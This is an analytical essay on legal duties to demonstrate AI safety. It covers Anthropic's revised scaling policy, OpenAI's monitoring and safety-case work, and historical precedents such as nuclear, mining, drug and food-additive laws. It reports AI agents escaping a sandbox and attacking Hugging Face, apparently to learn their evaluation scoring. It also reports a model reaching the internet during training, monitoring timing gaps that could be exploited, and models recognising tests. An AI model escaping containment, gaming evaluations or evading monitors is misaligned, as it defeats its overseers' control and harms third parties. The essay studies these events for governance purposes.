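Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not put those measures in place. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February 2026 version leaves out that language.

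The old commitment was always conditional. A footnote in the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the commitment to be binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

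A less noticed change matters more for whether anyone can demonstrate safety. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic had in effect given itself a duty to show that its models were acceptably safe once they reached a certain capability. When a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company would write an "affirmative case". According to the wording quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, the case had to identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain "how we have mitigated these risks to acceptable levels".

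The new policy has no such commitment. The relevant threshold now comes later, with a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. At that point, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. It promises to promote this recommendation but does not commit to following it alone.

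Anthropic gave several reasons for the overhaul. The grey zone had weakened the public case that AI was risky, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some safeguards for more capable models would be very hard for one company to achieve. As an example of such a safeguard, it cited a RAND report on protecting model weights from theft. RAND's highest security standard, which aims to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

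A law that applied to every developer would remove some of these obstacles. If Anthropic can't pause because its rivals would overtake it, a rule that also bound the rivals would solve the problem. Williams and Freund similarly argue that Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should push harder for regulation. A law would not help in the same way with stolen weights, because developers still couldn't keep out the best state hackers. A safeguards argument depends on keeping the weights secure, so this obstacle is evidence for the feasibility objection, at least for harms that a hostile state might want to cause.

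The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly measures or a pause. This incentive is strongest when the evidence could support either conclusion. A regulator could make the decision instead, although the company would probably still know much more about the tests.

### Reports of risk

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report describes what the company's models can do, how they might cause harm and which safeguards are in place, and assesses the overall risk. It also covers models used only inside the company if they could pose significantly more risk than the public ones. Williams and Freund say that the reports also explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead, and that no other frontier developer does this in a structured way.

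A safety case fails unless it concludes that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic can state in a Risk Report that the risk across the industry is unacceptably high and still release the model. This makes Risk Reports easier to write honestly when nobody can show that a model is safe, but it also makes them a much weaker check on release.

Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind; keep the commitment and use the exception, which would tempt it to claim that each release added little risk; or drop the commitment and say so. They preferred the last, reasoning that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. This is persuasive as a comparison of what one company can do alone, but it does not show that a legislature should accept reports instead of demonstrations, since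 a legislature has options that Anthropic lacks.

There is little outside checking so far. Anthropic sets its own safety goals, grades its progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports, an arrangement Williams and Freund describe as Anthropic "grading its own homework". An independent reviewer must examine a report only if it is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields that affect international security. In February, Anthropic said that none of its models yet required such a review, although it was running pilots.

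### OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's framework also matches safeguards to capability. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, because it might do harm before anyone outside the company has used it, as a group of models did in July 2026.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had placed the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to isolate programs from other systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, which investigated, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than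 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation would score them.

That evaluation was safe to run only if the sandbox held, and the sandbox failed. Monitoring could have been a second safeguard, but OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and on frontier runs of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

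OpenAI then built a broader system. Detectors read a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and if they cannot, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

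OpenAI replayed the recorded activity to see whether the new system would have helped in July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because OpenAI designed the system after studying the incident.

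A better test came on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an account of the company's November disclosures by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

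The September incident supports OpenAI's claims about monitoring and undermines its claims about containment. In August the company had said that its new network controls were designed so that no single compromise could give a model unauthorised internet access. About a month later, one misconfiguration seems to have given a model that access. Monitoring worked, but this was its only real trial. With nothing else known, the formula given earlier for a perfect record puts the chance of failure next time at one in three.

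Monitoring that raises an alert within 30 minutes, followed by 30 minutes of review, could let a model act for about an hour. That would have been fast enough in July, when the attack took more than a day to reach its target, but it would be too slow to stop a model from deleting a database or sending stolen files abroad, which could take a few minutes. The safety argument also depends on how much a model's reasoning reveals, and OpenAI has found that Astra's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's.

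### Safety cases as an aspiration

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI said this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case. But it called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

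OpenAI, a leading developer, was conceding much of the objection's second premise. But aviation sets an extremely high standard, and a developer that can't meet it might still be able to show that a risk is below 1 in 1,000. OpenAI was also writing about training runs, which are harder to assess than a finished model because the model keeps changing.

The guidelines themselves are practical. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists several of them:

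- Developers should use both AI agents and people to clean up training data, and should avoid rewarding models for exploiting loopholes.
- They should track how often a model recognises tests, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
- The programs that grade a model during training should not see its reasoning.
- Developers should attack their own sandboxes using partly trained versions of the model.
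- They should store records of agents' activity in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.

An inspector could verify most of these practices, which makes them useful to a regulator, but a list of good practices is not a safety case in Buhl and colleagues' sense. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, covers those later stages too. The company said it had introduced safety cases as one of its processes. It described using four layers of protection so that if one fails, another can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. During research it relies heavily on sandboxing, because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break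 out.

When employees start using a model for real work, it may get access to the internet, Slack, code and internal systems. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, along with monitoring and controls in the surrounding system, even though misbehaviour could now do more damage. OpenAI says it gathers evidence of alignment at each stage and requires a safety review before moving to the next. This is a sensible procedure, but the evidence comes largely from the kinds of behavioural test that models increasingly recognise.

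These layers may not fail independently, because a model that can escape a sandbox may also be better at avoiding a monitor. OpenAI has published figures on how individual layers perform, but to support a claim about a risk threshold, it would need an estimate of how often the layers fail together.

OpenAI has since gone further in principle. On 1 December, InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) described a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president. It would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to exceed a set level of capability. This would be an affirmative duty, but the proposal leaves open who would enforce it.

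The proposed measurements still need a lot of work. Capability would be measured mainly by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. For the first threshold, the company wants the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor the models, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. If such a rule had applied in 2026, Astra's decline in monitorability would have been directly relevant to whether OpenAI could proceed.

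### The view from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers, in addition to working with immature science, have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues recommended safety cases partly because other industries use them. Feakins and colleagues reason that this recommendation loses its basis if those industries' techniques do not carry over to AI.

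Their main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. A developer typically builds a model, tests it and then argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also run tests, such as firing birds at engines, but these are one step among many, and they consider an engine safe because of decisions made throughout its design. A proper safety case would start before training with a list of hazards. It would record each decision that reduces them, such as removing weapons-related material from the training data, and it would stay in use until the developer retired the model.

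The Hugging Face breach strongly supports this complaint. The agents caused the damage during an evaluation, so a safety argument written only to justify a release would have come too late. OpenAI's recent guidelines and its account of the three stages move towards what Feakins and colleagues recommend.

It is less clear that better engineering practice would produce a convincing safety case. Feakins and colleagues sketch one whose top-level claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They divide this claim into two parts, covering weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Elsewhere they suggest that a developer might accept as residual risk any covert behaviour that remains after training of the kind OpenAI and Apollo Research tried on o3 to reduce it. But if o3's awareness of being tested explains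 part of the improvement, more covert behaviour remains than was measured. A better-structured safety case would not show how much more, though a good one would at least make that uncertainty explicit.

Feakins and colleagues also recommend a principle from British safety law, that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this rule, a company may stop reducing a risk when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They offer it as a way around the problem that even a negligible chance of human extinction seems infinitely bad. It is hard to see how the rule helps with this, because if the harm counts as infinite, no precaution is ever grossly disproportionate and the company is never allowed to stop. The rule is usable only if someone puts a finite value on the catastrophe.

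Greenblatt, a critic from the AI safety community, argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. They accept that a badly made one can become "paper safety", a document that serves only to approve a decision already made.

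### Whether anyone understands the case

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, from August 2026, raises a newer worry that a company could have a polished safety case that none of its staff understands. Writing a good safety case used to show that the people who wrote it understood the system, because they could not have written it otherwise. Now AI systems can write coherent documents, and companies are under pressure to release quickly.

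The paper proposes that the person who approves a system should sign a statement of personal understanding. They would have to show that they can explain, reason from, challenge and revise the safety case, and predict what the system will do. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. A regulator could ask for this today because it requires no advance in interpretability. It would show whether an executive understood the argument, although the argument could still be wrong.

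To try out the method, the researchers imagined a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products, and asked what would happen if the agent schemed. They chose scheming because they could build on Google DeepMind's safety case. Working through the method led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They devised tests for the decision-maker but had not yet given them to anyone, so it is unknown whether the tests work.

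They also concluded that companies using frontier models would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, and that developers do not currently provide one. This is a problem for the modular scheme that McDermid and colleagues proposed, in which each product's safety case rests partly on the developer's. A robot maker, for example, would have to write its safety case without the developer's.

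### Scoring the companies' policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%.

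| Area | Best practice across all twelve | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Reducing risk | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risk | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 39% | 17% |

The scores measure companies' written promises, not their actions, and assigning them took some judgment. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 changes. Still, they help separate what companies cannot do from what they have not done. The avoidable shortfalls are largest in governance, where companies could copy established practice from other industries without a breakthrough in AI science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

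On analysing risk, however, even the best practices combined reached only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the necessary methods may not exist yet. The feasibility objection has the most support here. But every company also scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without defining them. A company can choose a limit before it knows how to measure the risk.

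California's SB 53 lets the state fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own policy, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that sets a precise limit may therefore take on more legal risk than one that promises to act "as appropriate". Unless a law also specifies what a policy must contain, it may lead companies to write vaguer ones.

### Which claims lasted

The claims that have held up are narrow. OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss-120b lacks High capability still stands, but it concerns a weaker model. Anthropic still believes that its models cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a new weapon, although it is not certain. It has also kept its ASL-3 safeguards, and its success in building them shows that a developer can at least attempt to argue that its safeguards will stop modestly equipped attackers.

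Companies dropped the claim that their strongest models could not help with known weapons or serious cyberattacks after their own assessments no longer supported it. Supporters of such inability arguments would have hoped for roughly this outcome, in which a company notices that its model has changed. The claim that a sandbox would contain OpenAI's agents failed when the agents attacked another company, which disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A regulator could reasonably accept an inability argument with a good margin and an expiry date, while refusing any argument that depends on a single barrier.

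Anthropic withdrew its promises to keep risk at an acceptable level and to provide an affirmative case about misaligned models, but nobody showed that they were false. It now publishes an assessment of the risk and its reasons for going ahead. A regulator could learn from such a report how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are, but the report need not contain a safety claim for the regulator to accept or reject.

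## What happened when laws demanded proof before anyone could supply it?

Lawmakers in other fields have demanded proof that companies could not yet supply, with different results. California's law kept out new nuclear plants for decades, and Wisconsin's kept out new sulfide mines. Drug makers learned to run the trials that Congress demanded in 1962. Congress also banned any trace of certain cancer-causing chemicals in processed food, then relaxed the ban for pesticides. A federal regulator let a company start building a nuclear reactor near Detroit and show later that it was safe.

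### California and nuclear waste

Spent reactor fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years, and in the 1970s the United States had no permanent place for it. Utilities kept it in pools of water beside their reactors.

California's Proposition 15, a 1976 ballot measure, would have required the state legislature to affirm that every aspect of nuclear power was safe, including emergency systems and waste disposal. According to *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (2011), supporters said it merely required appropriate safety restrictions, while opponents called it a thinly disguised moratorium. People now use almost the same words to argue about an affirmative duty to show that AI is safe.

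The measure failed, but the California legislature passed a narrower condition that year. The state's Energy Commission may not certify a new nuclear plant until it finds that "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" exists and that the federal government has approved it. The disposal must be permanent, and the legislature can overturn the finding. The legislature exempted four reactors at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre.

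Scientists had proposed many ways to dispose of the waste, such as burying it in salt deposits or under the seabed, placing it beneath ice sheets and firing it into space. People disagreed about whether any of these had been "demonstrated". Some argued that a technology is demonstrated once engineers can tell that it will work, and that research on waste had already reached that point. The Energy Commission disagreed, and in March 1978 it refused a request from three utilities to reconsider its negative finding, according to a record made at the time by the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator. The commission called the finding advice to the legislature and kept accepting applications.

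Few utilities would spend much on an application under those conditions. Planning a plant took 12 to 14 years, and Pacific Gas and Electric spent at least $10 million before it could give notice that it meant to apply. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that San Diego Gas & Electric had spent $100 million planning two reactors at Sundesert when the commission scrapped them in 1978. A candidate for governor predicted rolling blackouts, but they did not happen.

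The utilities sued, and in *Pacific Gas and Electric* (1983) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the condition. California could not have defended it as a safety rule, because only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants. The state argued instead that its purpose was economic, since reactors might have to shut down if their storage pools filled up. A legislative committee had described the waste problem as "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". The Court accepted the economic purpose and declined to look for another motive.

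According to the opinion, campaigners asked the federal regulator in 1977 to stop licensing reactors until it had determined that a method of permanent disposal existed. The regulator refused, reasoning that work on disposal was making progress and that utilities could store the fuel in the meantime. It and California largely agreed on the facts, including that no disposal site existed, but they reached opposite decisions because California required a site and the regulator required only progress.

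The United States still has no permanent site for spent nuclear fuel. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 1987, but the government abandoned the project after intense political opposition. More than 1,600 tons of spent fuel are stored 100 feet from the Pacific at San Onofre, according to the Office of Rep. Mike Levin's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station 2026 Report* (2026). For most of the past fifty years, the obstacle has been at least as much political as scientific, and a utility could do little about it.

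California legislators have tried to lift or narrow the ban since at least 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California*. A 2026 bill would have exempted reactors with federally licensed designs. Davis Vanguard's *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647* (2026) reports that, days before a committee hearing, the bill was rewritten to call for a study instead. The governor signed that version on 30 September (Newsroom America, 2026). Penn's *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (2026) explains that lawmakers now worry less about spent fuel than about meeting the state's clean energy goals. New Jersey had a similar condition for 40 years and dropped it in 2026. Its governor called the condition "an outdated standard that cannot be met", according to WHYY's *New Jersey lifts de-facto moratorium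 on new nuclear facilities*.

The condition was probably not the only reason that nobody built a plant. The utilities told the Supreme Court that they would not plan another one in California until courts had struck down much of the state's wider certification system. But a lower court found that they would revive their plans if those rules were struck down, so the rules as a whole mattered a lot.

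California's nuclear law is a poor guide to AI. Utilities could not supply the missing proof because only the federal government could approve a disposal method, whereas AI developers would be responsible for their own evidence and could at least work on it. A state can also keep a nuclear plant out, but a Californian ban on training would not keep a model away from Californians, because a company could train it in another state and still offer it in California.

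### Wisconsin and sulfide mines

Sulfide ore contains metals such as copper bound to sulfur. When miners expose it to air and water, it can produce acid, which washes heavy metals into streams. In April 1998, Wisconsin enacted a law that opponents called a mining moratorium and supporters called "Prove it First". According to the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the law, it passed 29 to 3 in the state senate and 91 to 6 in the assembly.

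Wisconsin Legislature (1998) requires an applicant to supply evidence that a mine in the United States or Canada, in sulfide ore capable of producing acid, has operated for at least ten years without polluting groundwater or surface water through acid drainage or heavy metals. The applicant must also show that such a mine has been closed for at least ten years without causing this pollution. The state's Department of Natural Resources (DNR) must verify the evidence, and it explained that a company had to submit water-monitoring data from the example mines. The law's requirements were clear, unlike the term "demonstrated technology".

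At the time, no known mining technique met the standard, according to The Daily Cardinal's *Sulfide mining moratorium set to be lifted after two decades* (2017). A company with a better technique in 1998 would have had to run a mine for ten years, then monitor it for ten more after closure. If one mine had to supply both records, the proof could not have come before 2018. The company also could not have opened that mine in Wisconsin without already having the proof.

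The department made the requirement somewhat easier to meet by letting the two records come from different mines. The Sierra Club objected that legislators had clearly meant a single mine, although the statute uses the phrase "a mining operation" in each half, which fits the department's reading. Supporters of mining cited the Flambeau mine near Ladysmith as a clean mine. But it operated only from about 1993 to 1997, according to Climate Solutions Law, a law firm's blog, so it could never show ten years of operation. Opponents denied that it qualified at all. A Sierra Club briefing quotes the geochemist Robert Moran as saying he knew of no metal-sulfide mine in the world that had met the criteria.

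Wisconsin had no operating sulfide mine between the law's passage and its repeal. Tiffany (2017) argued for repeal in *How Wisconsin can help America make things again*, quoting a view that the state already had the legal authority and technical ability to judge each proposal on its merits. The legislature passed the repeal on 7 November 2017 and sent it to Governor Scott Walker, who was in the assembly when it approved the original law.

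Norton (2017), in *Wisconsin and the Dangers of Sulfide-ore Copper Mining*, read the vote as a tacit admission that all such mines pollute. That goes too far, since a legislator might think that a well-regulated mine would be clean and that waiting twenty years to prove it was unreasonable. But Norton had a point, because the legislature had changed its mind about the jobs, while supporters of mining had not produced an undisputed clean mine in nineteen years.

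Letting another place go first works for mines because acid in a Canadian river does not reach Wisconsin. It would work badly for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because the harm would not stay in the place that went first. A frontier model is also unlikely to build up a ten-year record, because its developer will usually replace it much sooner.

### Proof that drugs work

Under a 1938 US law, a company had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Its application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intervened. Congress tightened the law in October 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. The FDA now had to decide on each application, normally within 180 days, and a delay no longer led to automatic approval. Companies also had to show that a drug worked.

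U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-781* (1962) requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective, and defines it as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. Such experts must be able to conclude fairly and responsibly from this evidence that the drug will do what its label claims under the conditions the label describes.

In a controlled trial, researchers compare patients who receive a drug with similar patients who do not. If both groups improve equally, the drug probably did not cause the improvement. British researchers published a famous controlled trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis in 1948, but such trials were still uncommon in 1962, and drug companies often relied on the opinions of individual doctors. So few companies had the evidence that the 1962 law required, but researchers already knew how to get it.

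Congress did not spell out what made a trial well controlled. Regulators and scientists worked out the standard after the law had made it necessary. The FDA's current rule, *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, says that the accepted characteristics "have been developed over a period of years".

Thousands of products already on sale had never met the new standard, but the FDA did not pull them all from the market. In 1966, it commissioned the National Academy of Sciences to evaluate the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, as *Regulatory Standards for Approval of Topical Dermatological Drug Products* (Braddy and Conner, 2020) recounts. By 1984, the resulting programme, the *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 still pending. About 30% of the products had failed the test after years on sale.

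New drugs had to wait for approval, but companies could keep selling older ones until the government had given notice, offered a hearing and found a lack of substantial evidence. *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970), a case that drug makers brought, includes the statutory passage. This arrangement was hard on patients who were buying useless medicines, but it kept the law from causing a sudden shortage.

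This is the most encouraging case for supporters of an AI safety duty, but drug companies had to prove something easier than AI developers would. A useful drug helps a fair share of the people who take it, so a trial with a few hundred patients can often show that it works. An AI developer would have to show that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, which a few hundred trials cannot do. Drug trials can miss rare side effects in the same way, which is partly why the 1962 law also required companies to record harm to patients and report it promptly.

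A drug company proves its claim for the uses listed on the drug's label, but a general-purpose model has no such list. The AI evidence most like a drug trial is an uplift trial, which tests one harm at a time.

### Cancer and a limit of zero

In 1958, Congress added a clause named after James Delaney, a congressman from New York, to the law on food additives. The clause barred regulators from treating an additive as safe if it caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Congress put the same rule into laws on colourings in 1960 and on animal drugs in 1968.

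The effect of a ban on any amount of a substance depends heavily on how small an amount chemists can detect. A tomato sauce with 20 parts per billion of a banned substance will pass if the laboratory cannot detect less than one part per million, but fail if its instruments are sensitive enough to find the substance. ACSH (2012), an advocacy group opposed to the clause, argues that because detection has improved since 1958, zero tolerance "really means zero".

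The results were strange for pesticides. For raw crops, regulators balanced the risk to health against the need for an adequate food supply. Processed food could contain the residue allowed on the raw crop, but if processing concentrated it beyond that level, the zero-risk rule applied (Mintzer and Osteen, 1997, *New Uniform Standards for Pesticide Residues in Food*). The National Academies' *Regulating Pesticides in Food* gives the example of benomyl, a fungicide that becomes concentrated in processed tomato products. The law could therefore allow a suspect chemical on tomatoes but prohibit it in ketchup.

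Opinions differ on how much the clause mattered. *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, by the environmental group EWG, estimates that it affected perhaps 80 of 8,000 uses of pesticides on food, or 1%. But the agricultural economists Szmedra and Ferguson point out that regulators could not register a pesticide for use if it broke the rule in processed food, so a problem with ketchup could stop farmers from using a chemical in the field.

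In 1988, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to replace the zero-risk standard with a threshold. It would accept a residue if the risk was negligible, generally no more than one extra case of cancer per million people over a 70-year life. The EPA's threshold resembles those that Wasil and colleagues propose for AI, except that it specifies a period. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA had no power to make this exception. According to ACSH, regulators had mostly declined to enforce the clause to the letter until the courts intervened, after which useful chemicals began to leave the market.

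Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause in 1996, by 417 votes to 0 in the House and without objection in the Senate. The new standard for residues is "a reasonable certainty of no harm", according to the EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996*. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* notes that other food additives are still subject to the clause.

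In some ways the new law was stricter. It applied one standard to raw and processed food, made the EPA count exposure from drinking water and from similar chemicals, and added protections for children. It also ended the practice, which EWG had criticised, of weighing farmers' profits against public health for fresh food. Congress gave up only the limit of zero. That limit had lasted 34 years while regulators mostly worked around it, and Congress dropped it four years after a court insisted that they follow it.

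A law that barred the release of any model that had ever misbehaved in a test would have the same defect. Developers that tested more thoroughly would be less likely to comply, so the law would reward poor testing. But measuring a model's behaviour differs from measuring a residue. The amount of residue doesn't depend on whether anyone is looking, and better instruments measure it more accurately. Models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them, so an AI regulator cannot assume that its measurements will improve over time. Another difference is that most advocates of an affirmative duty for AI accept some risk.

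### Building the Fermi reactor first

In January 1956, the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit and 30 from Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors at the time, issued a construction permit that August without a public hearing. The Commission's own safety committee had been "at best noncommittal" about whether the reactor would be safe to run, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961).

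The commission's rules split the proof into two stages. To start building, the company needed only enough information for "reasonable assurance" that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at the site without undue risk. To run the reactor, it would have to show with reasonable assurance that the final design was safe. The commission conceded that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could operate without a credible possibility of releasing significant radioactive material. It expected research to settle the question before the reactor started.

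Three trade unions objected, and an appeals court agreed with them that the commission had to make the full safety finding before construction. In January 1961, while the case was in the courts, a small reactor in Idaho called SL-1 exploded and killed three operators. The auto workers' leader, Walter Reuther, used the accident as an argument against the Fermi plant. According to the Idaho National Laboratory, some people replied that the accident refuted his argument, because most of the radioactivity had stayed in the building even though it had no containment structure.

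The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision in June 1961. Justice Brennan wrote that reactors were changing fast, and that "problems which seem insuperable now may be solved tomorrow", perhaps during construction. The company was building at its own risk and might never get a licence. The commission could not consider the company's investment, and the reactor could reach full power only in steps, with a public hearing at each.

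Justice Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Black. Once a company had invested millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency would want to be responsible for a white elephant. Senator Hubert Humphrey had made the same point in 1954, when Congress was debating the law. Industry witnesses complained at the time that a company could spend large sums on a reactor and then be unable to run it. They wanted a guarantee, which Congress declined to give. Their request suggests that they did not expect momentum to win approval for every application.

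The commission did license the reactor. On 5 October 1966 it had a partial meltdown, which the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear (2016) marked on the fiftieth anniversary. A loose piece of metal had blocked coolant from reaching some of the fuel. The containment held and nobody was injured. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

The accident does not settle the argument between Brennan and Douglas. It happened after the commission had made its final safety finding, so an earlier finding by the same people might have been just as wrong. Nor does the accident show that the company's investment influenced the commission. The containment protected the public, and it did not depend on anyone having predicted this particular failure.

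Two-stage approval is attractive for AI because a developer could get permission to train a model and then make its full case before release. Letting a reactor's construction begin too early does not endanger the public, because a reactor with no fuel cannot melt down, but an AI model can cause damage before it is finished. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and in September another of its models reached the live internet during training. A first-stage permit for AI would therefore have to cover the risks of training and testing, and could not leave all the difficult questions for later.

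### What separated the outcomes

Five cases from one country are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in many ways. Three differences seem to explain most of what happened: whether applicants knew of a way to produce proof, whether a competent body could judge it, and how much the delay would hurt politicians.

| Case | Outcome | Known route to proof | Body that could judge | Political price of delay |
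|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1976 | Lasting halt, now 50 years old | None that a utility could take alone | State commission, dependent on federal approval | Low until clean energy goals made reactors attractive |
| Wisconsin, 1998 | Lasting halt, until repeal after 19 years | Only through mines elsewhere, over a decade or more | State department, using monitoring data | Low at first, then higher as legislators sought jobs |
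| Drugs, 1962 | New method became routine | Controlled trials | FDA, helped by the National Academy | Limited, because old drugs stayed on sale |
| Delaney clause, 1958 | Softened standard for pesticides | None once a banned trace was detectable | EPA, with no discretion over small risks | High once courts enforced the rule |
| Fermi reactor, 1956–1961 | Deferred proof | Research during construction | Atomic Energy Commission, which also promoted nuclear power | High, because Congress wanted a nuclear industry |

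Whether a company could produce the required proof itself mattered as much as whether there was any way to produce it. A drug company could pay for a trial and use the result, so the law gave it a reason to produce evidence. A Wisconsin mining company had to rely on data from other mines, and a Californian utility had to wait for the federal government, so neither could have done much to end the delay by spending money. Emission and exposure standards resemble the drug case because a company can meet them through its own engineering.

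By that test, AI falls in between. A developer can pay for an uplift trial, or attack its own safeguards and report how long they lasted. But researchers have not invented a method for showing that a highly capable model has no hidden goals. If a law required evidence on both misuse and hidden goals, a developer would be in the drug company's position on misuse. On hidden goals it would be worse off than the mining company, which at least knew what data it needed.

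A competent regulator seems to be necessary but not sufficient. Wisconsin's department knew exactly which data to ask for, but that didn't help while no company could supply them. The FDA had reviewed drugs since 1938 and could call on the National Academy when it needed more expertise. The Atomic Energy Commission had plenty of expertise, but it both regulated and promoted nuclear power until Congress gave those jobs to separate agencies in 1974. An AI regulator would need access to a developer's records and staff who could challenge its tests.

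How long each rule lasted depended partly on how much disruption the delay caused. Californians had other sources of electricity, so they barely noticed a halt. When the Delaney clause began to threaten pesticides that farmers across the country used, no member of the House voted to keep applying it to them. Congress had limited the disruption from the drug law by leaving older products on sale during the review, and a legislature could do the same with AI by exempting existing models. That would spare current users but not satisfy developers, who compete by releasing new models every few months and would start lobbying much sooner than Wisconsin's miners did.

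## Can a legal demand bring the missing methods into being?

Drug companies learned to run controlled trials because, after 1962, they could not sell a new drug without them. Supporters of an affirmative duty for AI hope that if developers could not release a model without good evidence that it is safe, they would similarly pay for research into how to get that evidence. Lawyers and economists call rules of this kind technology-forcing. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) defines the strategy as requiring a standard that nobody can meet with existing technology. If it works for AI, developers might be able to show that a model is safe a few years after a law passes, even if none can when it passes.

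### The legal basis

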